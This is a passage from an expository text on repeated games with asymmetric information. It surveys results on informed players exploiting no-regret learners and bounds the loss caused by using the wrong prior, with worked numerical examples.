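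*Last Round Convergence and No-Instant Regret in Repeated Games with Asymmetric Information* (Dinh, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner playing against an opponent who knows the payoff matrix. The learner doesn't know the matrix and has no prior, but after each stage it sees the payoff each of its moves would have given. This differs from Aumann and Maschler's game, in which the uninformed player sees only the moves.

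In Dinh and colleagues' algorithm, the informed player alternates between two kinds of stage. At odd stages they play a minimax strategy, which keeps the learner from drifting away from its own minimax strategy. At even stages they mix in a little of the best reply to the learner's last mixture, adding more the further the learner is from minimax play. The learner's mixture then converges to a minimax strategy, whereas two no-regret algorithms playing each other can cycle forever. Dinh and colleagues prove this for multiplicative weights and three related algorithms, under conditions on the learning rate or the equilibrium that vary by algorithm. With a constant learning rate μ and *n* moves, multiplicative weights comes within ε of minimax play after about 4 ln(*n*)/(με²) stages. If the learner also has a minimax strategy that uses all its moves, the informed player's shortfall from the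 best reply at each stage, averaged over stages, shrinks to zero.

The informed player gains stability from this but no higher long-run payoff, because the best reply to a minimax strategy earns only the value of the matrix. No other strategy would earn more, since the no-regret property keeps the long-run average from exceeding that value. In Game A, each state's matrix has value 0, so a learner that saw its payoffs would bring the long-run average down from 1/4 to 0, even without knowing which states were possible.

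The informed player can still profit while the learner is learning. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) shows that the total gain over the value against a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights is at most ln(*m*)/η, where *m* is the number of the learner's moves and η is its learning rate. The best strategy is to play the same mixture throughout. For example, in state α of Game A, the informed player can always play Top while the learner gradually gives up Left. With η = 0.1 and discrete stages, the informed player earns about 7.2 in total, however long the game.

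When play proceeds in separate stages, the informed player can also gain by alternating between two mixtures, because the learner reacts one stage late. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends both results to a broad family of no-regret algorithms with learning rate η. A fixed strategy earns a surplus of order 1/η if the learner has inferior moves to unlearn. In most randomly generated games, alternation earns a surplus of order η*T* over *T* stages. A learner can keep both surpluses small by choosing η of order 1/√*T*, which limits the surplus per stage to order 1/√*T*. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) distinguishes three noise regimes for learners with noisy information.

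Learners can lose far more in games that are not zero-sum. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) recounts a result on repeated auctions in which a seller captures the entire gain from trade when the buyer uses an algorithm such as multiplicative weights. But the paper also proves that in such games, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best strategy against a learner who always plays the best reply to past play. *Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) shows that, when both players are rational, an uninformed player cannot always make up for their disadvantage through repeated play alone.

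### Errors in the prior

The informed player may also have the wrong prior. Sandomirskiy gives a short argument that bounds the effect of this error. For any fixed pair of strategies, the average payoff in each state does not depend on the prior, and the overall payoff is the prior-weighted average of these state payoffs. If no payoff exceeds *M* in absolute value, changing the prior from *p* to *p*′ therefore changes the overall payoff by at most *M* times the sum of |*p^k* − *p*′^*k*|. Since this holds for every pair of strategies, the same bound applies to the value of the game and to what any one strategy guarantees.

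With two states, let *d* be the error in the probability of α, and let *R* be the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs. Adding a constant to every payoff does not affect the comparison, so we can replace *M* with *R*/2, and the bound becomes *Rd*. A security strategy computed for the wrong prior *p*′ guarantees at least *v*(*p*′) − *Rd* at the true prior *p*, where the best possible guarantee is at most *v*(*p*′) + *Rd*. Using the wrong prior therefore lowers the player's guarantee by at most 2*Rd* per stage, however long the game.

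The loss is often much smaller than the bound. Suppose the player assumes an even prior when the true probability of α is 0.55. In a long Game A the bound is 0.1 per stage, but the coin guarantees 0.225 and the best strategy guarantees 0.2475, a loss of 0.0225. Game C is more sensitive to the same error. Its bound is 0.6, and the split into 1/4 and 3/4 guarantees 0.85 instead of 1, a loss of 0.15.

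An error in the prior also makes every later belief wrong. If the player starts from a probability of 0.1 for α when the true probability is 0.2, and makes moves that are six times as likely in α as in β, they calculate a belief of 0.4 when the correct one is 0.6. The error has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, but the bound on the loss still holds because it applies to the strategy as a whole.

A player who knows only that the prior lies within some range can check a strategy's guarantee at the two ends of that range. Like the value, the guarantee of a fixed strategy is concave in *p*, so it is lowest at one of the ends. For instance, if the probability of α in Game A is between 0.4 and 0.6, the coin guarantees at least 0.2 per stage. The guarantee still holds if the opponent has the wrong prior.
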